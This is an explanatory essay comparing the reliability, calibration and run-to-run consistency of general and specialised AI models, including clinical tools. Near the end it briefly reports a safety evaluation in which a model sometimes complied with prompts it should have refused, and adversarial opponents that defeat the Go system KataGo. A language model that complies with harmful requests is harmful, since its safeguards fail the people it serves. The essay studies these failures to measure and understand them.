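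Prompts also matter. Feng and colleagues gave the general models each question with little further instruction, and they accept that better prompts might have improved the answers. Wu and colleagues found that a prompt encouraging complete recommendations improved the general models' results and worsened the clinical tools', although the clinical tools stayed ahead. In the NYU study, a referee suggested matching the length or format of the answers, but the researchers declined because they considered these part of what a clinician gets from each product. That is reasonable for a buyer's comparison, but it makes the cause of any difference harder to find.

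### Specialised products built on language models

Neither study compared a narrowly trained model with a broadly trained one. Another referee of the NYU study pointed out that both clinical tools are built on language models and are generalists within medicine. The researchers changed their title in response. They suggest that scale and reasoning across fields may matter more than medical tuning, but concede that the tools' architecture is unknown, which makes it hard to say why the tools did worse.

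The general models had web search in both trials, so they could look things up too. The clinical tools differed from them in some unknown combination of medical training, choice of sources, hidden instructions and layout. Feng and colleagues sensibly conclude from their result that engineering for a particular group of users can help. Their result counts in favour of premise 2 and the NYU result counts against it, but neither is much evidence for or against premise 1.

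### What neither trial measured

Neither group asked the systems how confident they were, so the trials don't measure calibration. Both groups set the general models' temperature to zero, which suppresses random variation in the output, and neither reports how much the answers would differ when a question is repeated.

Severe errors also got little attention. The NYU physicians could flag answers as harmful, and the systems didn't differ significantly in how often this happened, but 100 queries are too few to compare rare failures. Feng and colleagues didn't ask about harm. Wu and colleagues had specialists rate 4,249 possible actions in advance for how much harm they could do, then counted the cases in which following a system's advice to the letter could cause severe harm. Palmer gives the ranges as 2.9% to 5.4% for four clinical tools, including OpenEvidence, and 8.9% to 24.6% for the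 general models. Doing nothing scored 37% on the same measure. Most of the severe errors were omissions.

This result supports Feng and colleagues on questions that came from neither OpenEvidence nor a hospital's chatbot. Together with the HealthBench reversal, it suggests that the clinical tools' versions and the browser access explain the NYU result better than the source of the questions alone does. But it doesn't show that OpenEvidence is safe. *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (UW–Madison School of Pharmacy, 2026) describes errors including a dangerously high drug dose and misread research. In *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties* (2026), Lotan, Omar and colleagues checked 4,979 of its citations and confirmed none as invented, but they didn't test whether the references supported the claims.

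### A trial that could settle the dispute

The two studies differed in their questions, graders, scoring and access. A better trial would vary these separately. An independent group could take questions from OpenEvidence, a hospital's general chatbot and referrals to specialists, then collect every system's answers in the same week through both API and browser. Physicians would then score the answers alone and in pairs, using the same criteria.

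If the winner changed with the source of the questions, regardless of how the physicians scored the answers, the disagreement would mostly come from which questions doctors send to which tool. If the winner changed with the scoring method on the same questions, the disagreement would come from the grading. If the same product won throughout, that would suggest the products had changed since the original trials. To learn anything about specialisation itself, the researchers would also need the companies to run their underlying model with and without the medical search and instructions.

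The organisers should recruit the graders without any company's help and include both specialists and non-specialists. Graders would need time to check claims against an agreed reference. Asking each question several times, and requesting a confidence level each time, would measure consistency and calibration with little extra work. Measuring severe errors would need a separate panel and many more questions.

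The tool that scores best in a study might not lead to the best care. In a randomised part of their study, Wu and colleagues gave physicians access to GPT-5.4. The physicians did better with it than without it, but they often left out its good suggestions and scored below many AI systems working alone. To find out which tool leads to better care, a trial would have to randomly assign doctors or clinics to different tools and follow their patients. Jonathan Chen, one of the study's senior authors, told Palmer that the technology changes faster than such trials can be completed. OpenEvidence's chief executive, Daniel Nadler, prefers to compare deaths, readmissions and medical errors between health systems that adopted different tools. That would be quicker, but health systems that choose different tools are likely to differ in other ways that affect their patients.

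## Whether general or specialised models know when they are wrong

A less accurate system can be safer if its confidence shows users which answers to check. That requires good calibration and discrimination. The trials of clinical tools measured neither, but other experiments have. Their results suggest that miscalibration could come from broad pretraining, the later training that turns a model into an assistant, or fine-tuning for a task. Most of a general model's breadth comes from pretraining, which seems to harm calibration the least.

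### Broad pretraining

Base models, which are language models that have had only pretraining, are often well calibrated even though nobody trained them to be. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. Suppose a model gives 70% to its preferred answer on a set of two-way questions but is right only 60% of the time. Its average loss on those questions is 0.696, and lowering the 70% to 60% would reduce it to 0.673. Pretraining repeatedly adjusts the model to reduce loss, so it should find most of the easy reductions. The researchers proved that a model is calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would reduce its loss, but they partly assumed that pretraining finds these adjustments.

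The explanation applies only if the model can predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to arrive at each answer. To test this, Nakkiran and colleagues sampled several answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence. They tested models of 0.5 to 70 billion parameters on four datasets. Base models were reliably calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but not when they reasoned step by step first.

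So broad training doesn't by itself make a model overconfident. But the explanation is weaker for niche tasks, because it depends on the test questions resembling a reasonably large part of the pretraining data. If notes like a hospital's make up a tiny part of that data, pretraining might leave the model miscalibrated on them, just as Dalla Riva's general model could miss a distinction that mattered only for rare antibiotic questions.

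### Turning a model into an assistant

Developers train base models further to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) credits Kadavath and colleagues (2022) and OpenAI (2023) with the finding that this preference training can damage calibration. The training seemed to concentrate probability on too few answers. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) attributes poor calibration partly to how benchmarks award points. Most give zero for both a wrong answer and "I don't know", so a guess with a 25% chance of being right earns a quarter of a point more, on average, than admitting ignorance.

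Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, confirmed the early finding on newer models. They compared six base models with their instruction-tuned versions on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Average accuracy rose from 68% to 73% with tuning, but expected calibration error (ECE) also rose, from 0.06 to 0.22. ECE increased in all six models, though by very different amounts. It rose from 0.06 to 0.11 in Llama 3.1 70B and from 0.06 to 0.42 in Gemma 3 4B.

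About five sixths of the increase came from the training and the rest from the chat format. The format matters because the models were more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own than when it appeared in the user's message. When the researchers changed only the prompt, presenting the model's answer as the user's before asking for its confidence, ECE fell by 0.10 to 0.26 on average, depending on how they asked.

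A larger study, *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (Ganesh, Dozier and Seals, 2026), found more mixed results. It tested 41 models on classifying users' requests to software by purpose, such as setting an alarm. Of the eight comparable pairs, the instruction-tuned model was worse calibrated than its base model in five and better in three. One of the three was Qwen2.5-7B, whose ECE fell from 0.173 to 0.066 after instruction tuning.

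Llama 3.1 8B appears in both studies, with opposite results. After instruction tuning, its ECE rose from 0.07 to 0.17 on MMLU but fell from 0.40 to 0.33 on the requests. The difference must therefore come from the task or the measurement. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues used the probabilities of the four answer letters. Ganesh and colleagues used the probability of the model's whole output, which depends on the length of the label, and they acknowledge that this is only an approximate measure of confidence. The base models that improved were also poorly calibrated to begin with, so they had more room to improve. The calibration results cover 500 requests from one dataset, and no model had more than 9 billion parameters. They show that instruction tuning doesn't always damage calibration, but they are too limited to establish how often it does.

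Developers may also be able to limit the loss of calibration. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) found that label smoothing, which trains a model to give each right answer a probability slightly below 100%, reduced calibration error with little loss of accuracy.

### How the confidence is measured

A specialist classifier usually has one output for each label, so its confidence is easy to read. A general model spreads probability over a whole vocabulary, and software has to convert that into a confidence for each label. If a model gives 9% to "joy", 1% to "sadness" and the other 90% to words such as "thrilling", software that allows only those two labels will report 90% confidence in joy.

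In *The Silent Vote*, Badhe, Tiwari and Shah (2026) reduced this distortion by counting the probability of words with similar meanings towards each label. On a dataset of 28 emotions, the ECE of a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model fell from 0.57 to 0.07. They tested only small models, but much of the apparent overconfidence in those models came from the software around them.

*LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers* (Cook and Song, 2026) compared many ways of measuring confidence on five text-classification datasets. The table shows results for three of these methods, averaged over nine general models. AUROC here measures discrimination.

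| Source of the confidence | ECE (lower is better) | AUROC (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| The model rates itself on a five-point verbal scale after answering | 0.150 | 0.636 |
| Agreement among ten sampled answers | 0.254 | 0.569 |
| Probability of each complete label | 0.223 | 0.764 |

The verbal scale gives the best calibration of the three, but is much worse than label probabilities at picking out errors. A hospital that wants to send doubtful codes to a human should prefer label probabilities, since it can correct their calibration later. A comparison between a general model and a specialist can therefore favour either one, depending on how the testers measured the general model's confidence.

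### Fine-tuning on familiar material

Fine-tuning creates a different problem for specialised models. In *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) suspected that models become overconfident when fine-tuned on questions they can already answer. They sorted the training questions of OpenBookQA, a science quiz, into "known" ones that matched what Llama3-8B had already learned and "unknown" ones that didn't. They then fine-tuned the model on sets of equal size with different mixtures of the two. Calibration got worse as the share of known questions rose, and even one known question in five caused some deterioration.

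The training curves suggest why. When the model was trained on known questions, its accuracy levelled off after about 200 steps, but its confidence kept climbing because the training objective still rewarded higher confidence. When it was trained on unknown questions, accuracy and confidence rose together. Training on known questions also left the model less able to distinguish its correct answers from its incorrect ones, with an AUROC of 0.77 after 600 steps, compared with 0.85 for training on unknown questions.

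Wang and colleagues see this as a tension between broad knowledge and calibration. If they are right, generality does reduce reliability here, but it does so in specialists made from a general model. A specialist trained from scratch has no prior knowledge to overlap with its training data.

Deleting the known questions doesn't reliably improve calibration. Removing a quarter of them improved it on one dataset and worsened it on OpenBookQA. The researchers' method, CogCalib, keeps the known questions and penalises overconfidence on them alone. During training, an example counts as known if the model's loss on it is below a threshold that CogCalib updates as the model learns. After ordinary fine-tuning, ECE on five multiple-choice datasets averaged 0.145 and ranged from 0.095 to 0.205. The version of CogCalib that uses label smoothing lowered the average to 0.045, with slightly higher accuracy.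 The largest model in the study had 13 billion parameters, so the effect could differ in larger ones.

Adapting a model can disturb its calibration even when it adds very few parameters. CLIP is a general model that classifies an image by comparing it with text such as "a photo of a dog". Prompt tuning replaces the fixed wording with a few learned tokens and leaves the rest of CLIP unchanged. In *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models*, Sharifdeen, Shamshad and colleagues (2026) tuned CLIP on 16 images per class, then tested it on those classes and on new ones. The table shows averages over 11 datasets for CLIP and three tuning methods.

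| Model | Accuracy, trained classes | ECE, trained classes | Accuracy, new classes | ECE, new classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, untuned | 69.5% | 0.036 | 74.3% | 0.044 |
| CoOp | 81.0% | 0.064 | 68.3% | 0.125 |
| MaPLe | 82.4% | 0.032 | 75.2% | 0.058 |
| KgCoOp | 81.2% | 0.060 | 73.7% | 0.037 |

All three methods made CLIP much more accurate on the trained classes. CoOp nearly tripled the average calibration error on new classes, but KgCoOp slightly reduced it, so the effect depends heavily on the method. A single dataset can also distort these averages. CoOp's ECE on the trained classes of an aircraft dataset was 0.257, and without that dataset its average on trained classes would be about 0.044.

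Sharifdeen and colleagues found that tuning tended to make the model underconfident on classes it was trained on and overconfident on new ones. Overconfidence on new classes is the more dangerous error in a deployed specialised model, because it makes unfamiliar inputs look routine.

### Medical models and their confidence

If premise 2 is true, a medical model should warn of its medical errors better than a general model does. Testoni and Calixto (2025) tested this in *Mind the Gap* with 1,810 questions from 11 clinical specialties. Six of their ten main models were general, two were built for reasoning and two were fine-tuned on biomedical text. The researchers sampled ten answers to each question and treated disagreement among them as uncertainty.

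The models ranked differently on accuracy, calibration and discrimination. Llama-3.2-3B, the smallest model, had the best discrimination overall but was among the least accurate and the worst calibrated. In obstetrics and gynaecology it answered only about half the questions correctly, yet it separated its right answers from its wrong ones better than any larger model. In paediatrics, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-70B was the most accurate, at 89%, but Llama-3.1-70B, at 85%, was better calibrated.

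The biomedical models were not consistently better at estimating their uncertainty. OpenBioLLM-70B estimated its uncertainty well in biomedical engineering but less well in cardiology and infectious diseases. On questions about procedures and operations, it had the highest accuracy (71.5%) but the worst calibration and discrimination. A hospital that chose it for that accuracy would get the least useful warnings about the model's errors.

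Testoni and Calixto also tried conformal prediction on three 70-billion-parameter models. In this method, the system returns a set of possible answers intended to include the right one 90% of the time.

| Model | Sets containing the right answer | Average answers per set |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B (general) | 85.5% | 1.08 |
| OpenBioLLM-70B (biomedical) | 90.1% | 1.40 |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B (reasoning) | 93.8% | 1.18 |

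Here the biomedical model met the target and the general model missed it, although the general model had done well on the earlier measures. The reasoning model's sets were more reliable than those of either model and smaller than OpenBioLLM's. None of these results suggests that medical training is what makes a model's confidence trustworthy.

### A predictor trained on many models

A confidence estimate can come from a different model than the one that answers. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) trained separate models on past answers marked right or wrong to predict whether an answer is right. They found little sign that a model predicts its own errors better than another model can. Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B were trained to predict, from the question alone, whether a given model would answer correctly, and they did about equally well for both models'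 answers. When they were also shown the answer, Qwen was better at judging both models' answers, probably because it could answer more of the questions correctly itself.

The researchers then compared a general predictor with specialised ones. They trained one copy of Qwen3-8B on the MMLU records of eight models, and eight other copies each on the records of a single model. The general predictor was more accurate for all eight models, by 2.2 percentage points on average, and its AUROC was 0.041 higher. Calibration was about equal. For Gemma3-27B's answers, the general predictor's ECE was 0.029 and the specialised predictor's was 0.037. For Llama3.1-8B's answers, the figures were 0.023 and 0.017.

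The general predictor also worked for models whose records it had never seen. It did better on Phi-3-mini's answers than a predictor trained on them, and about as well on Qwen3-32B's. This is a clear counterexample to the idea that sharing a predictor across tasks must make it worse at each one. The general predictor did learn from about eight times as many records as any one specialised predictor, because the researchers held the total number of records equal. But anyone building a general predictor would get the same benefit, which is the usual one from pooling data.

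The advantage was smaller when the questions changed. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the general predictor had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.105, compared with 0.023 for a predictor trained on TriviaQA records. The general predictor transferred more easily to new models than to a new dataset.

### What labelled data can correct

Xiao and colleagues closed most of that gap by using 5% of the TriviaQA records, or roughly 700 marked answers, to adjust the general predictor's confidence scores without retraining it. Its ECE fell to 0.031. Its AUROC was already equal to the specialised predictor's, at about 0.90. So most of the specialised predictor's advantage in calibration came from having labelled examples of the task.

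The simplest correction of this kind is temperature scaling, which *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) describes as widely used and often more effective than techniques applied during training. A classifier gives each option i a score zᵢ and converts the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling first divides every score by the same number, T:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Suppose a system choosing between two diagnosis codes gives them scores of 2.2 and 0. With T = 1, its confidence in the first code is 90%. If it is right in only 75% of such cases on labelled notes, an engineer can set T to 2, which halves the scores to 1.1 and 0 and lowers the confidence to 75%. On a less certain note with scores of 0.8 and 0, the same T lowers the confidence from 69% to 60%. In practice, the engineer picks the T that gives the lowest loss on a few hundred labelled examples.

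Temperature scaling doesn't change which codes the system picks, so the system's accuracy stays the same. With two options, the ranking of the notes by the system's confidence also stays the same, and with more options it usually changes little. Temperature scaling can therefore repair calibration but can do little to improve discrimination. Testoni and Calixto's study used no such correction. Temperature scaling could have changed its calibration rankings, but probably not its finding that the smallest model discriminated best.

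A fair test would give the general model the same labels as the specialist. Otherwise, it compares the raw confidence scores of an untuned general model with those of a specialist that has already learned how often it is right on this kind of input. Even without those labels, the general model doesn't always do worse. Cook and Song used the commercial classifier Jev as a reference. Its developer, TypeSafe AI, trained it specifically to give calibrated decisions, although users can apply it to any set of labels. Jev had an ECE of 0.086 and an AUROC of 0.801. The best set-up of Qwen 3.5 9B, a general model, had an ECE of 0.053 and an AUROC of 0.793, but its accuracy was about four points lower. Cook and Song picked that set-up after seeing the results of many, so its figures somewhat overstate its performance.

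Correcting a model takes fewer labels than training a new one. In *Does System One Transfer?*, Fadli, Rusdah and colleagues (2026) measured how many labelled sentences a small classifier needs to judge sentiment as well as Jev does without any. In nine of ten regional languages of Indonesia, 500 were not enough for a simple classifier. The criterion was strict, since the low end of the classifier's estimated range had to reach Jev's score. The classifier's average score was higher than Jev's in four of the ten languages. Still, 500 labels were barely enough to build a competitive specialist for one language, while temperature scaling has only a single number to estimate.

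### When the inputs change

A correction fitted to one kind of input may not suit another. Wang and colleagues fitted a temperature for the model they had fine-tuned on OpenBookQA, then applied it to questions from other fields. ECE fell only from 0.234 to 0.213 on psychology questions and from 0.192 to 0.174 on history questions. The correction was weak even on OpenBookQA, where ECE fell from 0.112 to 0.099. CogCalib acts during fine-tuning, and its best version for unfamiliar subjects had an ECE of 0.095 on psychology and 0.063 on history. This suggests that preventing overconfidence during training carries over to other subjects better than rescaling confidence afterwards.

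Sharifdeen and colleagues found a similar pattern with images. Temperature scaling reduced CoOp's ECE from 0.064 to 0.030 on trained classes, but only from 0.125 to 0.095 on new ones. It slightly reduced MaPLe's ECE on trained classes but raised it from 0.058 to 0.073 on new ones, and it raised KgCoOp's ECE on both. A single temperature can't raise confidence on familiar classes while lowering it on unfamiliar ones. However, the scaled and unscaled versions also differ in accuracy, which temperature scaling doesn't change, so some of the differences in ECE probably come from separate training runs. The researchers' own method, which keeps the tuned text representations statistically close to CLIP's originals, reduced CoOp's ECE on new classes to 0.048.

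New inputs can also harm discrimination while leaving average calibration intact. Fadli and colleagues found that Jev was no worse calibrated on regional languages than on Indonesian, although they had predicted it would be. Its ECE was lower in two of three datasets and not significantly different in the third, because its confidence fell roughly in step with its accuracy. But the error rate averaged as answers are added one by one, from most to least confident, was higher in all three. Fadli and colleagues conclude that Jev had become worse at ranking its errors. Some of the increase must reflect the larger number of errors, since this average rises with the error rate even if the ranking is equally good.

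Either way, a confidence threshold chosen on Indonesian text would let more errors through on Buginese or Madurese. An operator who checked only the ECE would miss this, and temperature scaling would help little because the average confidence was already about right.

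## Consistency across runs and rare failures

Even a well-calibrated system may handle an input correctly one day and wrongly the next, or fail on a rare input that no test included. Researchers have measured run-to-run consistency in many general models, but they have done little to compare general models with specialists on either problem. The evidence on premise 2 is therefore weakest for these two problems, which can have the most serious consequences.

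### Fifteen agents, five runs each

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, as agents on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer service, and the researchers used 26 of its 50 airline tasks because the other 24 contained errors. They ran every task five times, with the temperature at zero where the model allowed it. Results still varied, partly because of tiny rounding differences that depend on server load.

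Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* gives each agent's scores, averaged over the two benchmarks. The table shows the means of those scores for the five least accurate and five most accurate agents. All the scores except accuracy run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Measure | Five least accurate agents | Five most accurate agents |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 33% | 77% |
| Overall reliability | 0.73 | 0.85 |
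| Outcome consistency | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Calibration | 0.54 | 0.86 |
| Discrimination | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Robustness (all kinds) | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Robustness to rewording | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Safety | 0.90 | 0.98 |

The top five are right more than twice as often as the bottom five, but their overall reliability is only 0.12 higher. Rabanser and colleagues describe the same pattern over two years, with large gains in accuracy and small gains in reliability.

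"Small" fairly describes the gains in consistency and discrimination, but calibration improved a lot. Robustness had little room to improve because even the weaker agents scored about 0.9. Those scores may be high mainly because the test was easy. The researchers made a fifth of tool calls fail at first, but in their published pseudocode the software then retries them up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery. Only about 2% of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3) fail for good.

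Outcome consistency also depends on accuracy. For an agent with average accuracy a, it can't fall below (2a − 1)². An agent that is right 80% of the time scores at least 0.36, while one that is right half the time can score zero. Because repeated failure also counts as consistent, the least accurate agent, at 16.7%, ranks fifth of the 15 on this measure. This weakens the study's finding that smaller models are often as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest this is because larger models have more ways to attempt a task, but some of the smaller models' consistency must come from repeatedly failing the same tasks.

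(An error in the preprint also exaggerated the problem. Its formula gave a score of zero to every task on which the five runs disagreed at all, even four to one. The published version corrects this.)

The change from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5 is a typical example. According to Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and the matching page for GPT-5.5, accuracy rose from 60.3% to 79.5%. Calibration rose from 0.73 to 0.89 and discrimination from 0.57 to 0.72, but outcome consistency rose only from 0.80 to 0.83.

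The kind of task made a larger difference. GPT-5.5's overall consistency was 0.84 on τ-bench and 0.61 on GAIA, according to Princeton's *Agent* page for the model. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's fixed set of tools and rules makes consistent behaviour easier, although the two benchmarks also differ in difficulty. If they are right, giving a general model a narrower job can make it more dependable without changing the model.

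### What repeated runs reveal

Agents with similar average scores can suit different users. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) ran coding agents five times on each engineering task. Claude Opus 5.5 earned full marks on 26.6% of its runs and GPT-6 Astra on 23.4%. Opus earned full marks at least once on more tasks (47, compared with 36 for Astra), but Astra earned them on all five runs for more tasks (15, compared with 9 for Opus).

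The paper sensibly recommends Opus to users who can check several attempts. Its recommendation of Astra to users who need a single attempt to be right is less convincing, because Opus is slightly more likely to get full marks on a single attempt at a randomly chosen task. Astra's advantage is that once it has succeeded at a task, it is more likely than Opus to succeed at that task again.

The variation tends to be concentrated in a minority of tasks. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), results varied on 25.3% of the 87 tasks repeated with the model Sonnet. The standard deviation across repeats was 0.35 on those tasks and 0.007 on the median task. Tasks that Sonnet had first passed tended to go worse on a repeat, and tasks that it had first failed tended to go better, so the changes cancelled out in the average scores. On a set of 50 tasks, the share that varied ranged from 18%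 for GPT-Sol to 46% for Sonnet, though the mix of earlier passes and failures differed between models.

Safety behaviour also varies between runs. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, Broadwater (2026) sent a model each safety-test prompt 100 times. The model failed, for example by complying with a request it should have refused, about 5.5% of the time at temperature 0 and 7.6% at temperature 1. Broadwater argues that testing each prompt only a few times underestimates the risk. This is true of the number of prompts that can ever cause a failure, but even one run of each prompt gives an unbiased, though less precise, estimate of the average failure rate.

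When conditions get harder, however, randomness is the smaller problem. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) tested 16 models on clean versions of tasks and on versions with several added hazards. The five strongest fell from 92.9% to 46.3%. Thirteen of the models ran four times, and all 13 lost more to tasks they could no longer solve on any attempt than to tasks they solved only sometimes. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 93% of the clean tasks in one attempt, but only 44% of the hazardous ones in at least one of four attempts.

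The paper claims that hazards hurt the strongest models most. This is true in percentage points, since the success rate fell by 46.7 points for the strongest five and 24.5 for the weakest five. But the strongest five started with a higher success rate and kept about half of it. The average model still solved about half of the tasks it had solved in clean conditions.

### Small changes to a request

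Users rarely type the same request twice, so variation in a model's performance across similar requests may matter more than variation across identical ones. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) started with 541 prompts with requirements that software can check, such as a minimum number of words. A language model wrote nine variants of each prompt. Three reworded the request, three added a harmless extra instruction, and three changed the task or a detail such as the word count. A tested model passed a case only if it met the requirements of the original prompt and all nine variants.

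GPT-5 satisfied 95.9% of the original prompts but passed 78.4% of the cases. Results for individual instructions were more extreme. The last column of the table shows the expected pass rate if each prompt were an independent draw, which is the single-prompt rate raised to the tenth power.

| Instruction | Model | Single prompts passed | All ten passed | All ten, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
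| Use only capital letters | Qwen3-32B | 69.2% | 12.0% | 2.5% |
| Use only capital letters | GPT-5 | 80.4% | 44.0% | 11% |
| Keep to a word count | Qwen3-32B | 83.1% | 40.0% | 16% |
| Keep to a word count | GPT-5 | 96.0% | 88.0% | 66% |

Qwen3-32B's fall from 69.2% to 12.0% is unsurprising, because a model that fails about three prompts in ten will seldom pass ten in a row. Both Qwen3-32B and GPT-5 did better than they would have if their failures were independent, so the failures cluster in certain cases. GPT-5 held up far better on word counts than Qwen3-32B did on capitals, but part of that gap comes from the instruction, because GPT-5 also struggled with capitals. Only a few dozen cases test each instruction, so the figures are rough.

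Some of this unreliability is easy to remove when software can check the answers. When Dong and colleagues sampled three answers to each prompt and used software to pick one that met the requirements, the small model Qwen3-4B overtook the best open model in the study, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. Hospitals can't use this method for diagnosis codes because they have no software that can check whether a code fits a note.

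### Whether bigger models are less reliable

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) made the best-known claim that progress has made models less dependable, in *Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable* (*Nature*). They tested the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on tasks such as addition, anagrams and science questions. Models that were larger and trained more heavily to follow instructions gave more correct answers. But they also answered questions that earlier models would have avoided, often wrongly, and people checking the answers missed many of the errors. Even the best models made mistakes on questions that people considered easy, so users could not count on error-free answers by keeping to simple tasks.

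The newest model in that study was GPT-4, and later results don't support the study's title as a general rule. In Dong and colleagues' tests, GPT-3.5 Turbo passed all ten prompts in 27.9% of cases and GPT-5 did so in 78.4%, and larger models usually beat smaller ones. Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration, robustness and safety generally improve with size, but consistency doesn't.

The tendency to answer when it would be better to decline has partly persisted. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) tested four models on school mathematics problems that had no valid answer. The models reliably noticed when information was missing or evidence was invented. But all four tended to calculate an answer when the problem rested on an impossible premise, and all were vulnerable to contradictory instructions. These models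 are no longer new either (the strongest was o4-mini), but because all four shared these weaknesses, switching between them wouldn't fix the problem.

*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, July 2026) revived the stronger claim. Chakrabarti had models write long factual answers, checked each claim, and estimated how the share of unsupported claims changed from the start of an answer to the end. The table shows the results for the Qwen3 family on one benchmark. The last column can be calculated from the two before it.

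| Model size (parameters) | Unsupported claims at the start | Relative rise by the end | Implied rate at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 63.0% | 14% | 72% |
| 1.7 billion | 38.3% | 49% | 57% |
| 4 billion | 26.5% | 87% | 49% |
| 8 billion | 21.2% | 97% | 42% |
| 14 billion | 18.7% | 82% | 34% |
| 32 billion | 11.1% | 153% | 28% |

The largest model makes fewer unsupported claims at the end of an answer than the smallest makes at the start, although Chakrabarti concludes from the rising third column that bigger models are less reliable. The largest model's relative rise is large mainly because it starts from a low base. In percentage points, the increase is 9 for the smallest model and between 15 and 23 for the others, with no upward trend among them.

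The same problem affects the finding that errors tend to follow errors. The 8-billion-parameter model was 1.71 times as likely to make an unsupported claim after another unsupported claim as after a supported one, while the ratio for the smallest model was only 1.08. But after a supported claim, the larger model made an unsupported one 29% of the time and the smallest model 74%, so their rates after an unsupported claim were about 50% and 80%. An error predicts another more strongly in the larger model, but even after an error, the larger model is less likely to make another.

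Some compounding does seem to be real. When Chakrabarti used a stronger model to steer the choice of words after a model started to go wrong, unsupported claims fell by 35% to 74%. What the data don't support is the headline. Nor did the study include any model above 32 billion parameters, so it can't say how today's leading models behave. (On the other two benchmarks, the 32-billion model was slightly less accurate than the 14-billion one, the only exceptions to the trend in this family.)

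Toby Ord argued in a February 2026 post, *Hazard rates for AI agents decline as a task goes on*, that agents' risk of failure falls as they work through a long task. The hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next stretch of work, given no failure so far. But the hazard measured across many tasks can fall even when it stays constant within each one. Suppose half of all tasks carry a 50% chance of failure every hour and half carry 10%. The overall hazard is 30% in the first hour and 24% in the second, because more of the hard tasks have already failed. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) argues that repeated runs can identify how the risk changes within a task, while the usual curves of success against task length can't.

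### How specialists fail

None of these studies compares a general model with a specialist. They are good evidence that general models are unreliable, but not that generality is the cause, since a specialist might have done no better on the same tests. Dong and colleagues came closest to such a comparison when they fine-tuned a small model on prompts related to their benchmark. This steadily raised the model's reliability, while fine-tuning on unrelated instructions slightly lowered it.

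Some specialist systems are clearly more consistent from run to run. KIRI's dictionary gives the same codes for the same note every time, and an ordinary classifier with fixed weights very nearly does. But this is because they don't use random sampling, not because they are narrow. A fine-tuned language model that writes out its answers can vary between runs, as a general one does.

Specialist models also have rare failures, and shortcut learning is a common cause. A model learns a shortcut when it relies on a feature that predicts the right answer in its training data but not elsewhere. In *Generality*, Gaynor describes a tumour detector that had actually learned to detect rulers in scans, and a detector of malicious network traffic that had learned to recognise operating systems' default settings. Both did well on held-back data but were useless in practice. Gaynor gives no source for either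 story, but other cases of shortcut learning are well documented.

In *Variable Generalization Performance of a Deep Learning Model to Detect Pneumonia in Chest Radiographs*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) fine-tuned an image-recognition network on X-rays from two hospital systems. About 34% of the X-rays from one system showed pneumonia, compared with 1% from the other. Predicting pneumonia from the hospital system alone therefore gave an AUROC of 0.86, and a network could identify the system from the X-ray almost perfectly. The pneumonia detector scored 0.93 on new X-rays from the same two systems but 0.82 on X-rays from a third, a drop that an ordinary test on held-back images would have missed.

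Underspecification makes such failures harder to predict. Many models usually fit the training data equally well, and chance can decide which one training produces. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained sets of models that differed only in their random starting point. The models did about equally well on standard tests but diverged on harder ones. For example, models that detect diabetic eye disease differed much more on photographs from a camera type missing from the training data. A hospital that retrained its specialist model on the same data could therefore get the same test score but different rare failures.

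The most dramatic example is KataGo, a specialist system that only plays Go and plays it far better than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes a trained opponent that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it was not good at ordinary Go. Human amateurs could learn to win the same way. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences, and newly trained opponents overcame all of them.

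KataGo had one task, fixed rules and practically unlimited practice, so its severe failures are evidence that narrowness alone doesn't prevent them. The failures came from a deliberate search for weaknesses, so they are a poor guide to how often KataGo would lose to someone playing normally. They are more relevant to a fraud detector, which faces people looking for weaknesses, than to a system that codes discharge notes.

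### Broad training and unfamiliar inputs

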